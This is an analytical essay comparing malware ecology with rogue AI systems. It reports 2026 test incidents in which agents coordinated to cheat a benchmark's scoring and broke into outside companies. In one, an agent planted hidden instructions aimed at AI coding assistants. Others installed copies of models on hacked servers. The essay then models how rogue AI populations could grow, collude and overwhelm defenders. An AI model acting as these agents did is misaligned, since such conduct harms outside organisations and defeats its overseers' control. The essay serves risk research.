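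Malware often evicts its rivals from devices such as routers and cameras, which have little computing power to share. The Mirai botnet shut out competing malware in 2016. In late 2025, RondoDox, a botnet of routers, cameras and web servers, was shutting down rival malware and cryptocurrency miners, then checking repeatedly for their return. Eviction is direct competition (−/−), or worse for the loser. It also protects the machine from later arrivals, so a well-defended botnet can provide something like biotic resistance.

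Whether two malware families compete or share a machine may depend on how they make money. A program that mines cryptocurrency loses income whenever another program uses the processor. One that steals passwords needs the machine only briefly, so it loses little if others arrive later. Similar species may likewise compete more than dissimilar ones, but testing the idea for malware would require counting how often many kinds of malware compete with or help one another.

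Rivalry between malware families can also end by agreement. In 2010, the password stealer SpyEye offered buyers an option to remove its competitor Zeus from infected machines. Caballero and colleagues found the GoldInstall service distributing both programs that August. Later that year, the creator of Zeus reportedly gave its code to the creator of SpyEye, and the two products began to merge.

### What happened when police removed Emotet

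In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers, Eurojust announced in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues report in *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (2023) that the police also sent infected computers an update that would uninstall Emotet on a set date. Ukrainian police arrested two people who ran its network.

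This comes close to a removal experiment, though it has no comparison group. If Emotet's customers depended on it, they should have declined after its removal, and if other delivery services had been losing business to it, they should have gained business.

The second prediction was more accurate. Boyarchuk and colleagues write that BazarLoader and IcedID filled the gap for a while. Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and botnets, reports in its *Botnet Threat Update Q1 2021* (2021) that the operators of IcedID, Dridex, QakBot and TrickBot sent large volumes of malicious email that quarter. All four programs appear in CERT-FR's account of Emotet's customers. Their operators could evidently spread them without Emotet, whereas the scale insects of Christmas Island depended on their ants.

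It is harder to tell how much of the gap they filled. Spamhaus found 1,660 new botnet control servers in that quarter, up 24% from 1,337 in the previous one, and presented this as a sign that other malware was moving in. But Emotet topped its list of families for the quarter, because Spamhaus had been helping the police take down Emotet's servers. CERT-FR put the number of active Emotet servers at about 300, close to the whole increase of 323. The rise may mostly reflect the search for Emotet's servers. It would be better to compare how many computers each of the other families infected before and after January.

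Competitors also copied Emotet's methods. Six months after the takedown, Spamhaus reported that other botnets were inserting malicious messages into real email conversations, a trick Emotet had made popular.

In November 2021, Emotet returned with help from TrickBot's operators, who were former customers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, noticed that machines infected with TrickBot had begun to install Emotet, whereas Emotet had previously installed TrickBot. Emotet's operators were not yet sending spam and relied on TrickBot's operators for their first new infections, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. In the first half of 2022, Boyarchuk and colleagues recorded nine waves of Emotet attacks on customers of one technology company.

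Each family had now helped the other to spread, which makes this one of the clearest mutualisms in malware. TrickBot's help was also important during establishment, when Emotet had no network of its own. But the programs needed human help to bring this about. Boyarchuk and colleagues say many people believe that members of the Conti ransomware gang pushed for Emotet's return. The police had removed the infections, but most of those who could rebuild Emotet had remained free.

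### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe, North America and elsewhere have targeted the programs that get other malware onto computers, in a campaign they call Operation Endgame.

| Action | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets | 4 arrests, 16 searches |
| May 2025 | New variants and successor groups | About 300 servers, 650 domains |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | 1,025 servers |
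| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey and StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

The campaign has also taken cryptocurrency exchanges offline and pursued customers of Smokeloader, a pay-per-install botnet. Those customers had bought access to victims' machines for purposes including ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and spying through webcams. Police identified them from a seized customer database.

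The strategy assumes that a few programs act as keystone facilitators. Caballero and colleagues had argued similarly in 2011 because there seemed to be far fewer pay-per-install services than malware families. They also warned that criminals could easily set up new services, so they advised going after the people who ran them.

Both the argument and the warning have some support. Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) reports that Gootloader, one of the latest targets, was an entry point for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States, with losses of about $28.8 million since 2018. But the May 2025 action partly targeted groups that had replaced those hit a year earlier. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that DanaBot, another target,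 had returned by November 2025. StealC needed further action within five months of June 2026. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) says the police had kept watching for new StealC servers, and that the number taken down had reached 102.

The number of servers seized measures how much the police did rather than how well it worked, like the number of hectares baited on Christmas Island. If the targets were keystone facilitators, ransomware attacks should have fallen after each action, and fallen most among groups that relied on the programs removed. The announcements include no figures on this. Because police targeted several malware families at once in most of these actions, it would also be hard to tell which removal caused any change.

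Research on other kinds of cybercrime suggests that takedowns can have wider effects. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a global operation against websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. Traffic to the seized services dropped substantially. The paper also reports signs that users saw more risk and that such services were becoming less popular in general, but describes these changes as almost impossible to attribute directly to the police. It contrasts this outcome with that of a coordinated action against LockBit, a ransomware operation that resurfaced a week later.

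### Whether the programs or the markets do the helping

The clearest difference between malware and species is that malware has operators who plan, pay and change partners. Evil Corp, the group behind Dridex, apparently used Emotet's services from 2017 until March 2020, then introduced new ransomware and delivered it through SocGholish. It could make this change without waiting for a mutation to arise and spread. An operator can also keep a malware family going by buying new installations, even if the family never spreads by itself. In ecological terms, such a family is not established, just as a fish is not established in a lake if it lasts only as long as people stock it.

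Some malware programs interact without any deal between people. Nimda needed no one's agreement to use the openings Code Red II had left, and Netsky removed Bagle against the wishes of Bagle's makers. In pay-per-install, by contrast, the downloader installs a particular program because someone has paid for it, and it will install a rival's program on the same terms.

The market also serves developers of software other than malware. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found that developers of programs such as browser hijackers and ad injectors paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. The networks that served them drove more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Because such a market helps anyone who can pay, critics of the meltdown hypothesis could object, as they did about the Great Lakes mussels,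 that the help does not especially favor invaders.

Most of the well-documented help among malware families therefore comes from trade between the people who use them. The line between what people do and what programs do would be less clear for software that chose its own partners, as AI systems that break into computers might. For ordinary malware, the distinction could be tested if police arrested a service's operators but left its downloaders running. Help that depends on trade should end, so new deliveries would stop, but openings that any program can use would keep helping newcomers until someone closed them.

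None of this evidence shows that help between families makes malware accumulate at an increasing rate. The number of families could be growing because more people are writing malware, which is the equivalent of colonization pressure. As in the Great Lakes, ruling that out would require records of the newcomers that failed.

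## Evidence of AI systems helping other AI systems

Most help among malware families comes from deals between the people who run them. AI agents can help one another without such a deal. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task using tools such as a web browser, and it can pass on what it finds to other agents. In July 2026, hundreds of agents did this during a security test at OpenAI and together broke into another company's systems.

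A rogue AI system acts and keeps itself running outside the control of its developers and operators. The agents in the 2026 tests took unauthorized actions, but they depended on computers that the testers provided and could switch off. The tests therefore provide evidence about how AI systems treat one another when they exceed their instructions, but not about rogue systems that have established themselves.

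### Copies, related models and unrelated systems

Many agents can run the same model at once, each with its own task and memory. When these copies help one another, they resemble the ants in a supercolony, which belong to one species. Different models from one developer may share much of their training, so they are more like strains of a single species. Only systems from different developers correspond to different species, so only help between them would be the kind of facilitation involved in invasional meltdown.

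About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI incident, but nearly all of them ran one of two models, both made by OpenAI.

### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI traces the agents' communication to May 12, 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software, asking for the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. By July 4, agents were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI replaced it two days later, which erased the messages, but agents had started a new message board by July 8.

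As with Emotet, the network was gone but those who could rebuild it remained. The main model in the July test had been in training while the first board existed, and its agents soon found another way to communicate.

That test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a given flaw to break into a program. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete as instructed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

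The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Shared discoveries drew agents into the attack. One agent found working login credentials on July 10 and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent posted instructions for doing the same. Among the 533 agents already active on the board, the share taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

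METR concluded that the group reached several milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. This is a judgment, since nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was.

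### Why the agents helped

Most of the agents had the same goal, so helping the group usually advanced their own tasks too. The investigators had AI analysts classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and some gave more than one. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications closely.

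Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them had less to lose than it might seem, because they had little computing budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others hesitated, and agents acting as recruiters pressured them.

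In these experiments, agents urged others to risk ending their own runs for the benefit of the group. This differs from peer-preservation, the term for an AI system protecting another from shutdown. Agents may therefore be willing to help the group without being willing to keep each member running.

The help also did little to increase the number of agents in existence. More joined the board on July 10 and 11 because OpenAI had started further batches, the equivalent of colonization pressure. Early on July 12, many stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts recruiting a running agent as population growth in its model of a population threshold, but the recruits at OpenAI still depended on OpenAI for their computers.

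### Help between two OpenAI models

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI offers to the public.

The Sol agents seem to have been less willing to join. The investigators received transcripts from 1,074 agents of the internal model and 122 Sol agents that had probably used the board. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran Sol, then 35 of the Sol agents on the board joined, or 29%, compared with 62% for the internal model. The two groups may also have had different tasks, budgets and starting times, so this does not show that training caused the gap.

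Sol agents did benefit from the board. One used a credential it found there to read ten protected records. Most agents on the board ran the internal model, so one of them probably posted the credential, but OpenAI does not identify which agent did.

Clearer evidence of help between models comes from July 19. In a separate test, agents running a third OpenAI model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the board. The later agents benefited and the earlier ones are not known to have gained anything, so this resembles commensalism.

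This required no communication or intention to help, as when Nimda used the backdoors left by Code Red II. The third model may not have needed the help, because agents had gained the same kind of access twice before by other means.

### When cooperation failed

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI had not included it, so submitting the codes would have been enough for a perfect score.

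Agents warned newcomers not to look at the codes, in case seeing them counted as cheating. The board therefore spread a mistake along with useful discoveries. The mistake may have lowered some agents' scores, though the investigators did not establish what most agents finally submitted. Copies of one model may be especially prone to this kind of failure, because they are likely to misread a document in the same way.

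Coordination also broke down in more ordinary ways. Agents agreed on signals to stop or delay one another's work, but some ignored them. One proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another asked everyone to wait, later found its work overwritten, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

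These incidents look more like confusion than sabotage, though the investigators could not reconstruct every motive. In one case, an agent considered keeping a method to itself because a rush of other agents using it might lead to a fix. This is a form of competition, as with malware programs that share a computer, because each agent that used a method made it more likely that all of them would lose it.

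Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first appears to have dropped the idea. But ethical doubts rarely had much effect, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### One developer's model installing another's

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can do when people tell them to spread. Each agent had to break into a practice server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that model needed to act as an agent. Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, are available to download, so Qwen agents could copy themselves. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own files, so they installed a Qwen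 model instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |

Refusals greatly affect some of these results. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in four of 40. Ability has also risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of its runs.

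Claude installing Qwen is facilitation, because one developer's system helps another's get started, whereas a Qwen model copying itself is reproduction. The researchers told Claude to install Qwen and gave it the files, so the result shows that such help is possible, but not that Claude would offer it unprompted.

In a further trial, a Qwen3.6-27B agent received one instruction and copied itself to three more machines, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain ran from Canada through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before Air and colleagues stopped it.

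Not every chain would get that far. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, though a real agent could keep trying. The targets were also easy, each with one simple flaw and no other defenses. These results are weak evidence of how long copies would survive on well-protected computers whose owners were trying to remove them.

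### A possible case of help across developers

The best candidate for unprompted help between different developers' systems is in *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The report covers 122 runs of a security test in July 2026, using seven models with open internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

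One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and instructions for using accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI's account does not specify which models those agents were running, but Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that Sol "likely" discovered what Mythos 5 had left. If so, one developer's system helped another's without anyone telling it to.

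That would be an important finding, but it is still based on an inference in a news report. The records of the Sol run could confirm it if they showed Sol opening the instructions and using one of the accounts. To count as facilitation, the material would also need to have helped Sol get further than it would have alone.

AI systems can also exploit one another. In the same test, a Mythos 5 agent hid instructions in a public software project to try to make AI coding assistants run harmful code. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the agent also left a fake message telling the next AI agent that its proposed change had been approved. A message that an agent leaves for other AI systems may therefore be meant to help them or to trick them.

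Other companies disclosed break-ins during tests that year. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had breached three outside organizations. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists similar cases, including a Meta model that reportedly exploited a flaw in a real outside service. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. These reports provide no evidence that another AI system then benefited from any of the break-ins, which would be necessary for them to be evidence of help.

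### Which kinds of help have occurred

| Relationship | Without instruction | On instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Yes, among hundreds of agents at OpenAI | Yes, Qwen models copied themselves |
| Different models, one developer | Yes, a third OpenAI model used what earlier agents had left | Not tested in these studies |
| Systems from different developers | One possible case, in AISI's test | Yes, Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen |

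Help between different developers' systems, which corresponds to facilitation between species, therefore has the weakest evidence. But few of these tests could have revealed it. Only OpenAI's models took part in the OpenAI incident, so the agents there had no chance to help another developer's system. Agents from different developers do meet elsewhere, such as on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that taking part in Moltbook may not make agents behave less safely, but this finding doesn't show whether agents there help one another.

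A direct test would put agents from two developers in a closed network and give them tasks that tempt them to exceed their instructions. Researchers would compare how each system does alone, with the other developer's agents, and with the same number of extra copies of itself. If a system did better with the other developer's agents than alone, that would show facilitation. If it did better still with extra copies of itself, that would show that different systems help each other less than copies do.

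## Whether separate rogue AI systems would make conditions easier for one another

The agents in the 2026 tests ran on computers that people supplied, so the tests cannot show how several established rogue systems would affect one another. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka wrote that nobody had yet observed the takeoff of a misaligned AI population. The argument that rogue AI systems could produce an invasional meltdown needs five premises, and only some of them have evidence so far.

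1. Several rogue systems exist at the same time.
2. They share an environment, such as the same cloud services and the same defenders.
3. What one system does helps others to establish, grow or last.
4. This help outweighs the systems' rivalry and the defenders' response.
5. The process feeds itself, so that each new system makes it easier for the next.

The first three premises would show only that one rogue system sometimes helps another. The fourth adds that this help is a net benefit, and the strong claim of meltdown also requires the fifth. The systems must be separate, not copies of one model working towards one goal.

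### Whether several systems would exist at once

Crawley and Tanaka list three ways in which agents could start more agents without permission. An agent could steal the keys that give programs access to a paid AI service, break into computers and run a freely available model there, or copy its own model to outside servers. A developer can cancel a stolen key but can't switch off a model running on someone else's computers.

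According to Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expects the "plausible robustness" of unauthorized deployments, meaning how hard they are to remove, to increase substantially within months.

Even so, rogue systems might not last long enough to overlap. If six appeared each year at random times and defenders removed each one after two weeks, two or more would exist at once only about 2% of the time. If each lasted six months, that share would be about 80%.

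Systems that overlap may also have little to do with each other. One hidden in a developer's data center and one on hacked servers abroad would use different machines and exploit different weaknesses. But the same security researchers might be looking for both, and both might depend on flaws in the same widely used software. They could therefore affect each other without direct contact, as bluegill help bullfrogs by eating their predators.

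### Four ways one system's activity could benefit another

Two rogue systems could form a mutualism by trading, for example, stolen logins for computing time. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, describes a freelance marketplace called the Black Box where customers hire rogue AIs. Criminal markets show that such trade can work, but also that outsiders can infiltrate it. A rogue system would struggle to tell an honest trading partner from an investigator, or from another AI trying to trick it.

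One system can also help another through what it leaves behind, such as the keys that agents running a third OpenAI model found. This kind of commensalism partly avoids the problem of overlap, because the two systems need not exist at the same time.

Stolen logins, however, don't stay useful for long. If defenders cancel a tenth of them each week, only about a third still work after ten weeks. A published AI model lasts much longer because people keep copies. In some of the replication tests by Air and colleagues, the agent decided on its own to download the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. People had put that model online, so the agent benefited from human help, like an invasive plant that gardeners have already spread. This would count as help from another AI only if a rogue system had stolen and published the model.

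Third, one rogue system could weaken the defenses that would have stopped another, as the crazy ants did by killing Christmas Island's crabs. Suppose a security team can investigate 20 break-ins a week. It can investigate all 15 caused by one rogue system, but if a second system causes another 15, then 10 of the 30 break-ins go uninvestigated and both systems become harder to catch.

A rogue AI system could also damage research. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional misaligned model, CoCo-Q, that quietly sabotages work on understanding and aligning AI because the results might expose it. CoCo-Q never tries to take over, but deploying a later misaligned model, CoCo-R, leads to an AI takeover. Such sabotage could help later systems even if the saboteur did not know they would exist.

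Finally, defenders might help one rogue system by removing another. If they shut down a system but don't repair the computers it had broken into, a competitor can take over those computers. This is release, so it counts against the argument for meltdown.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced one of several colluding AI agents but kept the incentive to collude, collusion formed again around the remaining agents.

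### Whether systems with different goals would cooperate

Trade requires some cooperation, and rogue systems might have conflicting goals. Most published arguments about whether AIs would cooperate concern systems far more capable than people, often under human supervision. These arguments only partly apply to rogue systems that are still weaker than the defenders they face.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such AIs would cooperate. It compares the situation to a city of feuding sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

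*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives a more detailed mechanism, using the analogy of two rival colonial powers and a local tribe that tries to play them off against each other. The powers hate each other, but they talk to each other far more often and easily than either talks to the tribe, so each learns what the tribe is planning and can outbid its offers. The essay argues that AIs could likewise negotiate with one another while humans could hardly take part.

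The essay also describes two stronger arguments as plausible but unnecessary. One is that excellent reasoners would think so similarly that they could predict one another's choices and cooperate without communicating. The other is that AIs could build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals, which would settle how to divide the gains. Both assume abilities that nobody has shown in current systems. The second requires AIs that can specify their own goals exactly and check that a successor shares them.

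The point about communication is also weaker for current systems. Investigators could read the messages on the OpenAI agents' board, so defenders can learn much of what such agents tell one another, at least until agents hide or encrypt their messages.

A reader replying to the same essay, however, argues that misaligned AIs would be misaligned with one another too. AIs that partly shared human goals might form a coalition with people, and the rest might form an opposing coalition that would break up once it had won. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can make collusion fail by using many different AI systems, limiting communication between them, and having some of them look for faults in the others' work.

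Only some of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion would hold among rogue systems. Having many systems with different histories and goals would make collusion harder, but nobody would be limiting their communication, and they would not all need to take part. A plan to deceive a human supervisor can fail if one AI reports it, whereas two rogue systems can trade stolen logins whatever the others do.

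*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an intermediate possibility, in which AIs keep one another in check but together act like an unchecked government towards humans. However, more capable AIs might not be better at cooperating. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that when several capable systems respond to one another, each move changes the situation for the rest, so having the right objective is no longer enough to ensure a good result.

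Two rogue systems with conflicting goals could still have reason to cooperate as long as defenders could remove both. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of lasting a year alone and a 30% chance if they share what they find. Even if they expect to fight later with even odds, sharing gives each a 15% chance of surviving both the year and the fight, which is better than 10%. Sharing stops being worthwhile if the other system is likely to use the information to attack first, or if defenders offer a better deal for reporting the other system. Such an offer might work while rogue systems are too weak to seize the reward.

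Experiments on current models also show that competing agents don't always refuse to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents could choose to use secret tools that gave them an unfair advantage over their competitors. Adding ethical cues led to refusals, but the paper warns that an attacker has no reason to provide such cues.

### Rivalry for computers and shared alarm

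Rogue systems with compatible goals would still need computers. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a future in which AIs copy themselves until resources limit their numbers. Once they reach that limit, any computer one system gains is unavailable to the others. While their numbers are well below it, they could help one another and lose little by it, much as the waterweed and mussels of the Müggelsee may have done while both were scarce.

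Competition might start early because large models need expensive hardware. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100 data-center chips and their smaller models on one A100. Machines with such chips are much scarcer than the routers and cameras that ordinary botnets take over. In the rogue replication scenario, a stolen model called Agent-2 quickly replaces most of the earlier rogue AIs.

Rogue systems could also harm one another by alarming defenders. Ecologists use the term "apparent competition" when two prey species harm each other by supporting a predator that eats both. Similarly, a careless rogue system might lead security teams to search for intruders, fix flaws and check who is renting computers, which would also expose quieter systems. In the Great Lakes, earlier invasions led to stricter ballast-water rules, which made it harder for later invaders to arrive.

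Early incidents could therefore either help later systems by overwhelming defenders or hinder them by making defenders better prepared. The outcome may depend on timing, because a sudden burst of incidents favors the intruders by giving defenders less time to adapt than a slow series would. In the earlier example, 30 break-ins a week leave ten uninvestigated. If the security team doubles its capacity within a month, from 20 investigations a week to 40, it can handle all 30 break-ins and has ten investigations a week to spare.

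Defenders might not adapt enough. In the rogue replication scenario, governments set up special teams and require cloud companies to verify their customers, yet the number of rogue AIs grows from about 100,000 to about a million in roughly five months. This growth is an assumption of the story rather than evidence. Partial defenses could also leave behind the systems that are best at hiding, which would make the next round of removals harder.

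### How a population threshold works

Crawley and Tanaka's model shows how cooperation could decide whether a group of agents grows. It is based on the strong Allee effect, which occurs in species where cooperation matters so much that small populations die out while larger ones grow. The effect is named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

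The model's equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

N is the number of active agents, and τ is the time one joint attempt to add more takes. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the population gains κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents because defenders remove them or the agents run out of resources.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. A successful attempt then adds one agent for every two already running, and a tenth of the agents disappear in each period. The population holds steady if 20% of attempts succeed, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In general, the required success rate is μ/κ.

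If agents worked independently, a larger group would gain and lose agents in the same proportions as a smaller one, so size would not decide whether it grew. But if they share discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often. Crawley and Tanaka represent an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work but solves only a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. They also assume that useful work increases in proportion to the number of agents. Together, these assumptions give

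p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate measured in a group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much a larger group helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold:

N = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10, but growth requires 0.20. With β at 0.035, the threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The laboratory would see the population shrink and might conclude that the model is safe, although a population of 500 of the same agents could grow.

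In this example, a population just above the threshold would grow slowly. With κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, a population of 1,000 would grow by about 1% per attempt, and one of 10,000 by about 4%. Whether that is a rapid takeoff depends on how long each attempt takes.

### How far to trust the threshold

The figure of 463 illustrates the model and does not estimate a real threshold. It is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With everything else in the example unchanged, those values put the threshold between about 88 and about 1,780 agents. Each fit used only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test didn't require agents to start new agents.

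The assumption about useful work matters just as much. The table shows what happens in the same example when Crawley and Tanaka change it.

| How useful work changes as the group grows | Population sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | Above 463 |
| More slowly, because agents duplicate work or spend time coordinating | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | Above 550 |
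| Rises, then falls because of congestion | Between 761 and 2,610 |

Congestion could make merging harmful. Two groups of 1,500 members could each grow, but a combined group of 3,000 would shrink. Crawley and Tanaka note that this happens only if the agents can't avoid congestion by leaving some members idle or splitting up again.

The model also assumes that κ and μ stay constant as the population grows, meaning that computers don't become scarce and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Rivalry and alarm would have their effect by changing κ and μ.

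Most importantly, the model describes one cooperating population. That population can include different AI models, as long as they all join in the same attempts and the mix stays the same. The main uncertainty about separate rogue systems is whether they would cooperate at all.

### Two groups that share some of their work

Crawley and Tanaka don't model separate groups, but their formula can easily be extended to show what sharing would have to achieve. Suppose two rogue systems have 300 agents each, and the other numbers are the same as in the main example. Both systems are below the threshold of 463 agents, so each would shrink on its own.

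If each group gains a fraction s of the other's useful work, through trade or leftovers, it performs like a group of 300 × (1 + s) agents. Both groups grow if s is more than about 0.54, because 300 × 1.54 is about 463, the threshold for growth. But if defenders respond by raising the success rate needed from 20% to 25%, the threshold rises to about 2,900 agents, far above the 600 that each group would match with complete sharing.

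| Share of the other group's work gained | Success rate | If growth needs 20% | If growth needs 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | Both shrink | Both shrink |
| 54% | 20.0% | Both hold steady | Both shrink |
| All | 20.7% | Both grow | Both shrink |

Whether the second group helps or harms the first depends on how much they share and how much extra alarm they cause. In this example, a small increase in alarm can outweigh the benefit of sharing. Complete sharing raises the success rate by only two percentage points, which is enough for the groups to grow because they were already close to the threshold. With κ at 0.5, they would shrink again if extra alarm raised losses from 10% to 10.4% of agents per period. Rivalry could have the same effect by reducing κ from 0.5 to 0.48.

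A group would also find it hard to gain 54% of another group's work without close cooperation. A password left behind by one group helps a second only if the second lacked it and can still use it. Two groups searching the same software for flaws would often find the same ones, which would add nothing.

However, the advantage of alarm depends on β being low. If β were 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 52 agents at a needed rate of 20% and about 99 at 25%. Each group of 300 could then grow without the other, even after the defenders' response. Sharing affects a group's survival only when the group is too small to grow alone but large enough for the extra work to take it past the threshold.

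Crawley and Tanaka recommend measuring how success changes as developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled tests, and re-estimating the threshold for each new model. They call this population pacing and ecological red teaming. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of no more than 16. To estimate s, developers would need to test two groups separately, then give each access to the other's messages and leftovers. To estimate the effect of alarm, developers would need to include defenders who could respond to what they found.

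### Whether the process would feed itself

The same example can show how mutual help between two groups might grow into a meltdown. Suppose that each group of 300 agents gains help equal to 10% of every other group's work. With six groups, each would perform like 450 agents and shrink. A seventh group would raise them all to the equivalent of 480 agents, enough to grow, and an eighth would raise them to 510.

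But each additional group might also cause more alarm. If each one raised the success rate needed by even a tenth of a percentage point, no number of groups would be enough. The benefit of sharing shrinks with each new group, while the alarm in this example keeps rising at the same rate. If defenders became overwhelmed, the effect would reverse, because each new group would then reduce the others' losses.

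Even if nobody became alarmed, the process could not continue indefinitely, because the supply of poorly protected computers with suitable processors is limited. A meltdown could still do great damage before reaching that limit. It could also happen in bursts, for example when someone publishes a stolen model that many new systems can use. But a single leak would cause only one burst unless those systems went on to steal and publish more models.

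The number of rogue systems could also rise through colonization pressure, because developers are releasing more capable models and people may deploy more of them carelessly or on purpose. In the rogue replication scenario, 70% of rogue AIs in November 2026 exist to earn money, mostly for the people and companies that deployed them.

To distinguish this from facilitation, developers and cloud companies could report each unauthorized deployment they find, including those that failed. Each report would say how the system obtained its computers, how long it lasted and whether it used anything another system had left behind. If the share of systems that survived rose only among those that used these leftovers, facilitation would be the likely cause. If it rose equally among systems that had no help, better models or weaker defenses would explain the rise.
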